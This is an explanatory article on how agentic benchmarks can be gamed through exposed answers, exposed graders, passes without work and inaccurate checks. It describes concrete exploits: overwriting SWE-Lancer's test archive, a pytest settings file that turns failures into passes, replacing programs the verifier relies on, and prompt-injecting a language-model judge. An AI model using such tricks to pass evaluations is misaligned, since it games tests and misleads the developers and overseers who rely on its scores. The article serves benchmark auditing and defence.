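# Implementation flaws in agentic benchmarks: how agents score without solving tasks

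## How an agentic benchmark produces a score, and where it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It runs a command, clicks a link or edits a file, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. An agentic benchmark tests agents on a fixed set of tasks. Each task has a computer environment to work in and an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Developers quote these scores when they release models, and companies use them to choose between models. Well-known agentic benchmarks include SWE-bench (repairing faults in open-source software), Terminal-Bench (jobs at a command line), WebArena (websites) and OSWorld (desktop programs).

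The environment and the grading procedure are software, so they can have bugs. Some bugs let an agent pass a task without doing it, because the answer is in a folder the agent can open or because doing nothing meets the test for success. Others cause an agent to fail a task it did correctly. In both cases the score stops measuring ability accurately, and readers can't detect the error from the score alone.

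### One task from start to score

One SWE-bench task concerns Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Its login code queried the database even when the caller supplied no username, and a user reported this as an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every SWE-bench problem starts this way, from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, paired with the change that resolved it. (SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024.)

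The harness is the software that runs the whole evaluation. It starts a container, an isolated, disposable Linux system that here holds Django's source code as it stood before the repair. Desktop tasks need a full virtual machine instead. The harness then gives the issue text to the agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold. The scaffold is the code that supplies the model with prompts and tools and carries out its commands. An agent's score is therefore a score for the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

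The agent might search for the login function, read it, add a line or two that return early when the username is missing, and run its own checks. The harness records each message, command and result in a transcript. When the agent stops, the harness saves the agent's edits to the source files as a patch, a list of changed lines.

The grader then applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass on the original code and are used to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

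Other benchmarks vary the last step. Terminal-Bench inspects the container as the agent left it. *MetaPI* (2026) describes how the harness copies in the tests after the agent has finished and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. WebArena checks the address and content of the page the agent reached and, for tasks that change data, the site's underlying records. OSWorld's scripts check files, settings and databases. What the agent says about its work should not affect the score. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but the outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database.

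### Why this is harder to secure than a multiple-choice test

A multiple-choice test needs little protection. A script compares the model's letter with a key on a machine the model never touches, so the model can get an unearned mark only by guessing correctly or remembering the answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, identify two differences when agents are tested. The setup includes an environment and tools as well as a question, and the result is unstructured (code, edited files or free text), so a simple comparison can't mark it.

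An agent with a command line can read or change anything that the environment's permissions allow. NIST, the US standards agency, says the problem of resisting gaming is "particularly acute" in agent evaluations because running code and reaching the internet let agents take routes that the task's author did not intend.

Unstructured results are probably the harder kind to grade. A grader can seldom tell whether a patch works by reading it, so it has to run the patch, which means the agent's code runs during grading. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on the observation that the agent continues to act through its code after the agent itself has stopped. Terminal-Bench copies the tests in late to keep the agent from reading them, but the tests then run in a container with whatever the agent installed or replaced, including tools that the tests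 call.

Scoring in a separate container does not by itself stop an agent from influencing its score. The SWE-bench harness uses a fresh container, but it applies the agent's patch there and reads the test results from a log that code in the patch can write to. In Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation framework, the scoring program runs outside the agent's sandbox, but when it needs to execute the agent's code, it typically does so inside that same sandbox. Houlamy and colleagues find variations on this arrangement in most of the frameworks they compare, with trustworthy scoring code that takes its measurements from an environment the agent controls.

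### Two conditions for a valid score

A pass shows that an agent has an ability only if the benchmark meets two conditions, which Zhu and colleagues call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It fails when an agent can solve the task without the ability, or has the ability but can't solve the task. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. It fails when the grader accepts an unsolved task or rejects a solved one.

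A benchmark lacks task validity when its tasks allow shortcuts or are impossible to complete. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them without computing anything. In WebArena, rate limits on the websites stopped agents from finishing tasks they may well have been able to do.

Outcome validity fails when tests are too loose or too strict. A wrong patch passes SWE-bench Verified if no test covers the case it gets wrong. As an example of tests that are too strict, OpenAI describes a task on pylint, a code-checking tool, in which the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue text, so an agent that fixes the fault but gives its function a different name fails.

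The two conditions can be hard to separate. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. It counts these tasks as solved if the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity in their introduction but later list it under checks of the outcome. Both readings are defensible, because they depend on what success means. If an unchanged database is enough, the grader is right and the task demands too little. But if the agent must recognise that the rules forbid the refund, the grader is wrong to pass one that does nothing.

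*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses "valid" more narrowly, calling a task valid if all solutions that satisfy the instruction pass and all others fail. This definition is close to outcome validity alone and does not cover how the agent obtained its solution.

### What a pass rate is made of

Let "solved" mean that the agent completed the task by using the ability under test, so that a copied fix does not count even if the software now works. Then:

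pass rate = share of tasks solved and accepted + share of tasks not solved but accepted

This holds by definition, since every task the grader accepts is either solved or not. A leaderboard shows only the sum. The following example uses invented numbers for two agents that each attempt 100 tasks.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and accepted | 36 | 42 |
| Not solved but accepted | 14 | 3 |
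| Solved but rejected | 4 | 6 |
| Not solved and rejected | 46 | 49 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 45% |
| Share actually solved | 40% | 48% |

Agent A leads by five points on the leaderboard but trails by eight in ability, and 14 of its 50 passes (28%) are unearned. NIST likewise warns that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. The errors can also cancel out. If the grader had wrongly rejected 14 of agent A's solutions instead of four, the agent's pass rate would have been the correct 40%, despite 28 wrong verdicts.

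The second term is hard to observe in an ordinary run because someone has to establish which accepted tasks the agent did not solve. It is easy to observe for an agent that takes no action, because the first term is zero and the whole score is unearned. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares scores instead, defining a "mislead gap" as the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. This gap can be smaller than the second term. Suppose that agent A copied the answer on all 14 of its unearned passes, but would have solved and passed five of those tasks unaided. Closing the shortcut would lower its pass rate by nine points, although the second term is 14 points.

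### Four classes of flaw

Sorting flaws by mechanism avoids the dispute over how to classify τ-bench. Four classes cover most of the flaws auditors have reported, excluding simple breakdowns such as WebArena's rate limits.

Exposed answers are solutions that the agent can reach during the run. Dan and colleagues recount that the containers for tasks in SWE-bench, and later in its successor SWE-Bench Pro, included future versions of the project's code that contained the fix.

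A grader is exposed if the agent can change the grader itself or the signals the grader relies on. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could still overwrite the archive's contents. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on the benchmark without completing any of the jobs.

Passes without work occur where the benchmark counts an empty, idle or trivial response as a success, as τ-bench does with its impossible requests.

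Inaccurate checks accept wrong work or reject correct work, even when the agent doesn't interfere with them. KernelBench tested programs on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the input. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated correctness by 31 percentage points. The check in the pylint task instead rejects correct work.

These are faults in the benchmark, not evidence of what an agent intended. Evaluators disagree about which runs to call cheating. Shao and colleagues explicitly separate faults from intent: an exposed file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never uses it, and a faulty scoring path can inflate a score without any strategy by the agent.

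In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past incidents and derived a finer scheme of eight classes of flaw, V1 to V8. They built it into BenchJack, an automated auditor whose attacks reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. The eight classes fit the four as follows.

| BenchJack class | Fault of design | Corresponding class |
|---|---|---|
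| V1 Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment, or even a process | Exposed grader; exposed answers if the answers are stored there |
| V2 Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, in a local file or a public download | Exposed answers |
| V3 Remote code execution into the evaluator | The grader executes or unsafely parses data that the agent supplies | Exposed grader |
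| V4 LLM-judge prompt injection | The agent's text enters the prompt of a grading model without safeguards | Exposed grader |
| V5 Weak string matching | Common words or numbers satisfy the check | Inaccurate checks; passes without work if one fixed reply fits many tasks |
| V6 Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code tests an easier property than the task requires | Passes without work; inaccurate checks |
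| V7 Trusting untrusted output | The score comes from a log or file that the agent can influence | Exposed grader |
| V8 Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights, write access to the host or open internet without needing them | None alone; worsens exposed answers and exposed grader |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. V6 falls into two classes because the checklist that accompanies the taxonomy assigns to it any task on which an empty response scores above zero. V8 differs from the rest because it "rarely breaks a benchmark on its own", according to Wang and colleagues. Internet access is harmless if nothing useful is online, but it exposes the answer if a solution has been published. The scheme catalogues ways to score too high, so it understandably has no class for tests that reject correct work, although those checks are inaccurate too.

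Two other lists classify these failures in much the same way. Houlamy and colleagues distinguish six kinds of attack, nearly all of them ways to reach the answers or the grader. They treat weak tests as the task author's responsibility, outside their framework's scope. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses two categories: "grader gaming", which exploits gaps in the scoring system, and "solution contamination", which is access to information that reveals the solution.

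### Memorised answers are a separate problem

"Contamination" more often means that the benchmark's problems and solutions were in the model's training data and the model remembers them. The Django login task is one of OpenAI's examples. Given the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue text, but no container or files to search, GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair, including the exact condition for returning early.

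Estimates of such recall depend on what counts as remembering. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models with only a task's identifier and small pieces of the issue from SWE-bench Verified. Each model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and could recall parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is firmer because the weaker grades of evidence include naming the affected file, which a model might manage from general familiarity with a popular project.

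Contamination differs from exposed answers in when the agent gets the answer. An agent that finds the solution on a website during the run has used an exposed answer, although some authors call this contamination too. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such finds in three levels: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers, pages containing the source passage behind a question, and pages with the answer itself. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) makes the same distinction by timing, treating whatever the model already knows as part of its clean performance and auditing only information that enters during the run.

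A benchmark's operator can block a website or delete a file that contains the answer, and a transcript will usually show whether an agent opened it. A transcript often won't show that an agent recalled the answer from memory, and Houlamy and colleagues concede that no grading framework can hide what a benchmark has already published. The main defence against recall is to use new or private tasks.

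The two problems interact through inaccurate checks. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later Django release. A model that was trained on the answer can pass a test that is too strict for anyone working from the issue text alone. Overly strict tests, which seem only to lower scores, can therefore favour the more contaminated of two models.

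## Audits with agents that do nothing: unsolvable tasks and trivial answers

The simplest way to find unearned passes is to run an agent that does nothing. An auditor writes a program that connects to the harness as an agent would, takes no action and ends the run. The harness grades it on every task, and the auditor examines the tasks it passes. The test needs no language model, so it costs almost nothing. Some variants send an empty reply, give the same answer to every question, or return all the data they can reach.

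A benchmark can have other flaws even if a do-nothing agent scores zero on it, since an agent has to act to read an exposed answer or change an exposed grader. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025, they credited only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, with reporting results for a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

### The free passes in τ-bench

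In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer and the agent under test works the service desk of an airline or a shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The abstract of *τ-Bench* describes the grading as a comparison between the database at the end of the conversation and an annotated goal state. Some tasks also list text that the agent's replies must contain. The score for a task is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

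reward = (final database matches the goal) × (replies contain all required text)

In the non-refundable ticket example, the goal database is identical to the starting one, and the task requires no text. An idle agent therefore gets 1 on both checks without opening the booking or reading the refund rule.

Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that runs many models through the same benchmarks, reports 50 airline tasks, so the do-nothing agent passes 19 of them. The GPT-4o agent's 35% would be 17.5 tasks, so it is presumably an average over several runs or a rounded figure. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports 115 retail tasks, of which the do-nothing agent passes about seven.

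Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as intentionally unsolvable tasks, but the idle run shows only that 19 tasks have an unchanged database as their goal and no required text. For most of them, the correct response is probably to refuse, but an idle agent could also pass a task because its answer key is wrong. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies.

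The flaw matters more under τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of k independent trials of a task. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing it four times in a row (0.8⁴). The do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k, so it compares better with agents that do the work as k increases.

### What the free passes do to a ranking

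Subtracting the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes would not correct every agent's score, because some agents fail many of those tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used one scaffold for all models on the 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 (30%), o3 (20%) and DeepSeek R1 (10%) all scored below the 38% for doing nothing. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes. An agent fails one of those tasks only if it makes a change it should not have made or the run breaks down.

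The 19 tasks therefore detect agents that act when they should refuse. But an agent that gives up gets the same mark as one that refuses for a good reason, and this can reverse a ranking. The two agents below are invented.

| Invented example, 50 airline tasks | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Passes where the database must change (31 tasks) | 3 | 10 |
| Passes where it must stay the same (19 tasks) | 18, all by giving up | 9, all by a reasoned refusal |
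| Pass rate | 42% | 38% |
| Share actually solved | 6% | 38% |

Agent C leads by four points because it abandons most conversations. Scoring only the 31 tasks that require a change would put agent D ahead, by 32% to 10%. But it would also leave out agent D's failures on ten refusal tasks, which an airline choosing between the two would want to know about. In retail, passes earned by doing nothing can move a score by only about six points.

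### Returning the whole database

Zhu and colleagues also built an agent that outputs all the data. It exploits the text check, which searches for each required string anywhere in the agent's replies. The check allows for differences in wording but ignores everything else in the reply, so an agent can match the right fact by returning the whole database. Some required strings are so short (the auditors' example is "4") that a random reply could contain them.

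The agent that returned the database scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail. Nearly all of the 40% is the do-nothing flaw counted again, although Zhu and colleagues list it as a separate overestimate. Returning the database earned one more task than doing nothing in airline (20 instead of 19) and about four more in retail (11 instead of seven). A benchmark could prevent this by asking for the answer in a separate field and comparing the whole field, but it would then reject some correct answers for their format.

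### Empty replies that pass elsewhere

WebArena also contains impossible tasks, for which the stored answer is "N/A". A language model judges the replies to these tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts an empty reply, which doesn't show that the agent recognized the task as impossible and doesn't tell the user so. As a result, an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena. WebArena's judging is loose in other ways too. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a question about a route's duration for which WebArena accepted "45 + 8 minutes", although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

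FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of field-work tasks, had a more basic fault. Some of its tasks ask the agent to list several detections or calculate a value. *FieldWorkArena* (2025) describes a sensible grading method that compares each answer with the correct one and marks it correct, partially correct or incorrect. The validator in the code did not do this, which nobody could have found by reading the paper. It checked only whether the final message came from the assistant, according to AI Beat (2026), which was reporting on a write-up by Wang and colleagues, the BenchJack team. An empty reply passed all 890 tasks, according to learnagentic, in *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up*. An agent that sent no message at all might have failed, which is a good reason to test with both empty replies and complete inaction.

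Shao and colleagues found a similar fault in July 2026 while examining records of real runs. The task was to summarize a book chapter, and it came from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's own validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the harness still gave it full marks. Although the agent had exploited nothing, rescoring with the validity check enforced produced a mislead gap of 1.00, the largest possible. Shao and colleagues recommend making the score depend on the validity check. They found the run in a batch of 105 that they had already picked out as suspicious, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

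Where a benchmark gives partial credit, an empty submission can earn much of it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own ComtradeBench, in which agents extract trade records from an unreliable data service. An empty data file with well-formed metadata and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, because the rubric rewarded the form of the report. Its correctness points, for example, depended on whether the number of rows matched the number the submission declared. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests for this before releasing a task by having the judge score an empty delivery, which should get close to zero, and a fabricated one, which should score clearly below real attempts.

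### Why keep unsolvable tasks at all?

τ-bench's refusal tasks test for a real failure, since customers ask for things that the rules forbid and agents sometimes comply. Deleting these tasks would stop agents that do nothing from passing them, but it would also remove that test. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded every database write in 2,160 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without added safeguards, agents changed the database when they should have left it alone in 11.1% of runs (19.3% in airline and 0.8% in retail). Those agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are old models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

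Newer models have trouble with a related kind of impossible task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) took tasks from existing benchmarks and removed tools that the solutions depended on. Even the best of nine models wrongly kept working in 23.5% of cases, and continuing often used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early would have.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that when a benchmark rewards only completion, an agent that lacks a necessary detail does at least as well by guessing as by asking. Similarly, a benchmark favours agents that never refuse if none of its tasks call for refusal.

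Tasks meant to be impossible also need checking, because some turn out to be solvable. With the supposedly critical tools removed, GPT-5.5 still passed 38 of the altered τ-bench tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 106. Either the agents could complete the tasks without those tools, or the grader accepted work they had not done.

### Grading a refusal

The database comparison is worth keeping because it reliably catches forbidden actions. Human annotators in Im's study confirmed 11 runs with a forbidden write, and τ²-bench's own scoring marked all 11 as failures.

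A benchmark could add a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the agent behaved properly, but Im's results are discouraging. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini passed ten or all 11 of those runs, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy document did not help. The strongest judge passed six. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the judges gave only an overall verdict on each run, without answering a narrower question such as whether the agent gave the right reason. Still, a benchmark that replaced its database check with a general judge would probably get worse.

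Im's own rule-based check also caught all 11. It compares whether the task calls for a write with whether one occurred, so it detects forbidden writes well. But like τ-bench, it would credit an agent that does nothing, because it would label every idle run on a refusal task a "correct refusal".

To keep idle agents from passing unsolvable tasks, a grader has to require something they do not produce. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how agents respond to misleading situations, offers a partial model. When the goal is unachievable, its agents can always take a suitable action, such as reporting the problem or messaging the user, and the rubric awards 0 to 2 points for the agent's reasoning and action together. An explicit report is better evidence than silence, but an agent that reported every task as impossible would also produce one.

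The reason for a refusal is harder to fake than the refusal itself. τ-bench's airline policy forbids cancelling a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking, and an agent can apply that rule only if it has looked up the ticket class and the booking time. The grader could check the log for the lookup and ask the agent to pick the applicable rule from a fixed list. It should accept only one choice, because agents could otherwise cite every rule. Requiring a particular lookup could fail an agent that learned the same fact from another tool.

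Matched tasks would provide a check without a judge. For each forbidden cancellation, the benchmark could include a permitted one, with the same customer and request but a ticket booked an hour ago, and give credit only for getting both right. An agent that does nothing or always refuses would fail every pair because it never makes the permitted cancellation. The benchmark would need more tasks, and an agent could still pass a pair by guessing correctly on both.

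### The τ-bench patch and later versions

The auditors wrote a patch, which is in *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the UIUC Kang Lab code repository that accompanies the audit. According to the repository's news list, a do-nothing agent no longer scores as high as 38% after the patch. (The entry is dated 14 June 2024, evidently a mistake for 2025.) Because the patch is in the auditors' own repository, it helps only those who apply it.

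Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, still scores airline tasks by the old rule, which multiplies the result of the database check by that of the required-text check. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), τ²-bench 0.2.0 (October 2025) used this rule for both airline and retail tasks, and version 1.0.0 (March 2026) still uses the same two checks for airline tasks. The maintainers branded version 1.0.0 τ³-bench and corrected some of the task sets, as systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* notes, and they now mark the original repository as outdated. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the τ² airline tasks and their reward, also has a language model assess policy compliance but gives that assessment no weight in the score.

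The retail tasks have changed more. In version 1.0.0, 112 of them are set up to combine the database check with a second check, in which a language model verifies statements about the conversation. These statements could provide the positive evidence needed to credit a refusal, but only 40 of the tasks contain any. The other 72, and two more that never had the second check, are scored on the database check alone.

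An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any airline task in version 1.0.0 that has an unchanged database as its goal and no required text. The corrections may have changed the number of such tasks, and running an idle agent again would show how many there are now. Princeton, by contrast, now bases its main results on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a subset that leaves out the 24 tasks with faults such as wrong answer keys and impossible dates. A refusal task with neither fault can stay in the subset, and an idle agent would still pass it.

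## Audits of what the agent can read and change

Auditors read the benchmark's code to find exposed answers and graders, which idle runs can't reveal. They list everything the grader uses to score a task, including stored answers, tests, programs and logs, and check whether the agent can read or change any of it during the run. Wang and colleagues advise reviewers to ask about every input to the scoring code, "what if the agent controlled this?"

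The agent's control can be indirect, as it is over SWE-bench's test log. To confirm a suspected flaw, auditors usually build a test agent that exploits it and check the score the harness reports. A high score proves that the flaw can be exploited but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, not that models exploit it in ordinary runs.

### Answers within reach of a browser or a download

WebArena gives the agent a browser and a request, such as finding a shop's best-selling product. The configuration files for its 812 tasks store each request beside its reference answer in plain text. The harness uses the request at the start of a task and the answer at the end, and it runs on the same machine as the agent's browser.

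WebArena did not restrict which addresses the agent could visit, and a browser can display local files as well as websites. Wang and colleagues' test agent opened each task's configuration file as if it were a web page and read the answer. The designers presumably considered the browser a sufficient barrier because an agent that can only click, type and visit pages has no command for opening files. Zhu and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that the agent had no access to the file system where the answers were. With a scaffold that includes a command line, an agent could read the files without using the browser.

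WebArena did not separate the harness's files from the agent's browser, so an agent could read the expected answers in the configuration file. On 335 of the tasks, the grader only compares text, so a copied answer is enough to pass. Other tasks check the address or content of a page, and the configuration file gives the expected values for those too. Keeping the answers on a separate machine would put them out of the browser's reach, and limiting the browser to the benchmark's own websites would block this particular way of reading them.

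MLE-bench, which sets agents data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, exposes the correct labels for its test data even though file permissions stop the agent from opening the folder that contains them. The benchmark created its hidden test set by splitting a public Kaggle dataset with a fixed random seed, so an agent that has the preparation script and internet access can download the same data, repeat the split and recover the labels.

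Changing the seed would not be enough, because many test rows keep identifiers that match them to the public data. Cutting off the internet would work, but some agents need a connection to reach the language model that runs them, so the harness would have to allow only that connection.

### Correct results left in memory

In KernelBench, the agent must write a program that performs a given calculation on a graphics processor faster than a reference program. To check a submission, the harness runs the reference program first, then the submission, and compares their results. According to Zhu and colleagues, the harness evaluates each submission in a separate process and clears the state between evaluations. However, the reference program and the submission still share a process, and therefore memory.

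Releasing a block of graphics memory does not normally erase it, so when the submitted program requests space for its output, it can receive the block that still holds the reference result. The output is then correct even if the program does nothing. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, lists such do-nothing programs among the common ways that models have gamed it. Zhu and colleagues describe a second method, in which the program reads past the end of its own memory to find the reference result.

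KernelBench measures whether a program is correct and how fast it runs. A program that computes nothing can do well on both if it picks up the reference answer from reused memory, but its extreme speed can give it away. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR inspected solutions by hand and removed one that was "way too fast", which it believed had obtained the answer this way.

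The harness could avoid the problem by running the submitted program first, when there is no reference result to find, or by overwriting the memory between the two runs. The Stanford group's changes in version 0.1 were intended to make the tests more robust.

### SWE-Lancer's locked archive

SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 freelance jobs from the hiring site Upwork, for which clients paid $1 million in total. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of task. In the first, the agent fixes a bug or builds a feature, and the harness grades the result with end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application as a user would. In the second, the agent acts as a manager and chooses between proposals, and the harness compares its choice with the original manager's.

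Zhu and colleagues say the designers discussed the risk of gaming and chose end-to-end tests partly to reduce it, since a superficial fix is less likely to pass a test of the whole application. Experienced engineers also verified each test three times, but these precautions help only if the harness runs the verified tests.

The tests were on the agent's machine in a ZIP archive, with a password evidently meant to stop the agent from reading them. One likely reason for keeping them there is that SWE-Lancer gives the agent a "user tool", which it can run at any time to try out the application. In Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the benchmark for the Inspect AI framework, this tool performs the same sequence of operations as the scorer and differs only in how it handles output and logging, so the test material has to be available throughout the run.

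A ZIP password stops anyone without it from reading the files' contents, but it doesn't hide their names or prevent changes to the archive. The agent runs Python scripts that can read and write anywhere on the file system. Without the password or any knowledge of what the original tests check, it can list the archive, find the tests for its task and overwrite them with one that always succeeds. The harness later opens the archive, runs the replacement and records a pass.

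The 100% score that Zhu and colleagues report for overwriting tests must refer to coding tasks, because the management tasks have no tests to overwrite. GPT-4o originally scored 8% on the 198 coding tasks in the public set. The public set that Inspect Evals describes has 463 tasks, 265 of them management tasks, so overwriting tests would guarantee a pass on only 43% of the whole set.

The harness could fix this flaw by keeping the original tests on another machine and copying them in after the agent has stopped. It could also compare the archive's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with a stored value before running anything. Miserendino and colleagues updated the dataset in July 2025, but the change they describe, removing the tasks' need for an internet connection, would not stop an agent from overwriting a local file.

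### Test results that the agent's code can write

SWE-bench protects its tests more carefully. The harness hides them from the agent and restores the official test files before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing those files. The research group Epoch AI still tells models not to modify tests, mainly to help honest agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a model that renames a method and then fails because the official tests use the old name.

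The harness restores only the files on a fixed list. Pytest, the program that runs many of the tests, automatically loads a settings file from the project's folder, which can contain code that changes how pytest reports results. If the agent's patch adds such a file, the reset leaves it in place because it isn't on the list. When the official tests run, the file changes any failures to passes before pytest writes its log. The grader reads the log and marks the task as solved. Wang and colleagues wrote such a file in nine lines of code, and it worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

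The settings file is only one way to exploit the lack of a boundary in SWE-bench between the code under test and the record of the result. Python tests import the code they are testing, so code from the patch runs in the same process as the tests and can write to the same log. After Wang and colleagues had a coding agent block the settings file by name, they used an ordinary project file in their next attack.

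Such a boundary is hard to add to tests of individual functions, which normally run in the same process as the code they call. It is easier to add to tests that check a program from outside, for example by sending requests to a running server and inspecting the replies.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of the benchmark's faulty tests and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were available. But Wang and colleagues showed that code in an agent's patch could replace the script that interprets SWE-bench Pro's test output, because both were in the same container.

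### Programs that the verifier borrows from the agent

Terminal-Bench copies its tests into the container after the agent's run, but the tests still depend on programs that were there during the run. The test script uses one of them to download an installer for the software that runs the tests. The agent typically has administrator rights, so it can replace any of these programs. In Wang and colleagues' attack, a substitute download program delivered a fake test runner that reported success without running the official tests, which were unaltered.

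Removing the agent's administrator rights would make some tasks impossible, since they involve installing and configuring software. Wang and colleagues recommend running the tests in a new container that receives only the agent's output. This suits tasks that produce a file but is harder when the task is to set up a working system, because the output is the container itself.

Terminal-Bench's rule for passing a task was also flawed. A task passed if every test result in the list was a pass, and an empty list meets that condition. A test run that crashed before producing any results could therefore have counted as a success. Requiring at least one result fixes this, though requiring a result for every expected test is better.

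FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming projects, combines both kinds of weakness. The verifier runs in the sandbox the agent has just used, and its last step is to write the score to a file that the harness reads. An agent can create that file in advance, and if the verifier crashes before writing its own, the harness reads the agent's version. The harness could prevent this by deleting old score files before verification and giving zero when no new one appears, but an agent could still tamper with the programs that the verifier uses.

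### Submissions that run inside the grader

Frontier-CS is a benchmark of open-ended computer-science problems. In its research track, the evaluator loads the submitted solution directly into its own Python process, where the submission can replace almost any function, including the one that calculates the score. A submission that did this received 100 out of 100 without containing a solution. A submission could also alter the library function that compares numerical results, or overwrite the baseline files used to calculate speed-ups.

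The evaluator and the submitted solution run in the same Docker container. The container helps protect the host computer from a malicious submission, which may be why the arrangement seemed safe, but it does not protect the evaluator from the solution. The evaluator could instead start the solution as a separate process, under a user account that cannot change the evaluator's files, and exchange only inputs and outputs with it.

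Some graders execute the agent's text even when the task doesn't require it. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a collection of tasks in several environments, the agent is supposed to submit its answer as a list of strings. The grader converted the answer into a list with a Python function that executes whatever it receives, and never checked that the answer was a list of strings. Wang and colleagues submitted program code as an answer, and it ran with the grader's permissions. The code replaced the routine that compares answers, so later database tasks passed as well. The grader could have used a function that reads data without executing it.

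Unlike Frontier-CS, OSWorld separates the agent from the grader by running the agent in a virtual machine and the grader outside it. For one task, however, the grader fetched a list of favourite applications from the virtual machine and executed the text as Python. The agent controlled that list, so it could run its own code on the grading machine and change the scores of other tasks.

Some answers in NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, are programs that the grader has to execute. It ran them in its own process after deleting any line that began with "import". The filter was presumably meant to stop submissions from loading extra libraries, but Python has other ways to load them. Running the program in a separate process would be safer here, too.

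### Language-model judges that follow the agent's instructions

An agent's reply can influence a language-model judge even though the judge never executes it. On some tasks, WebArena uses a language model to check whether the agent's reply matches the reference answer. The harness inserted the reply into the judge's prompt without marking where it began and ended. An agent could therefore include a sentence addressed to the judge, such as a claim that the rules require a verdict of "correct", and this might change the verdict. WebArena's designers had measured the judge's accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues note that the judge had no protection against adversarial replies.

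The evidence for this flaw is weaker than for the others. Wang and colleagues give an example of a manipulative reply but no success rate against a real judge. In their full attack on WebArena, a stand-in program answered the requests meant for the judge as well as those meant for the agent, so the judge was never tested. They count all 812 tasks as won, but on tasks that use a judge, that count doesn't show that an agent could have won by its reply alone. They also rate the judge flaws they found among the least severe. They do cite Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), who showed that adversarial text can manipulate language-model judges.

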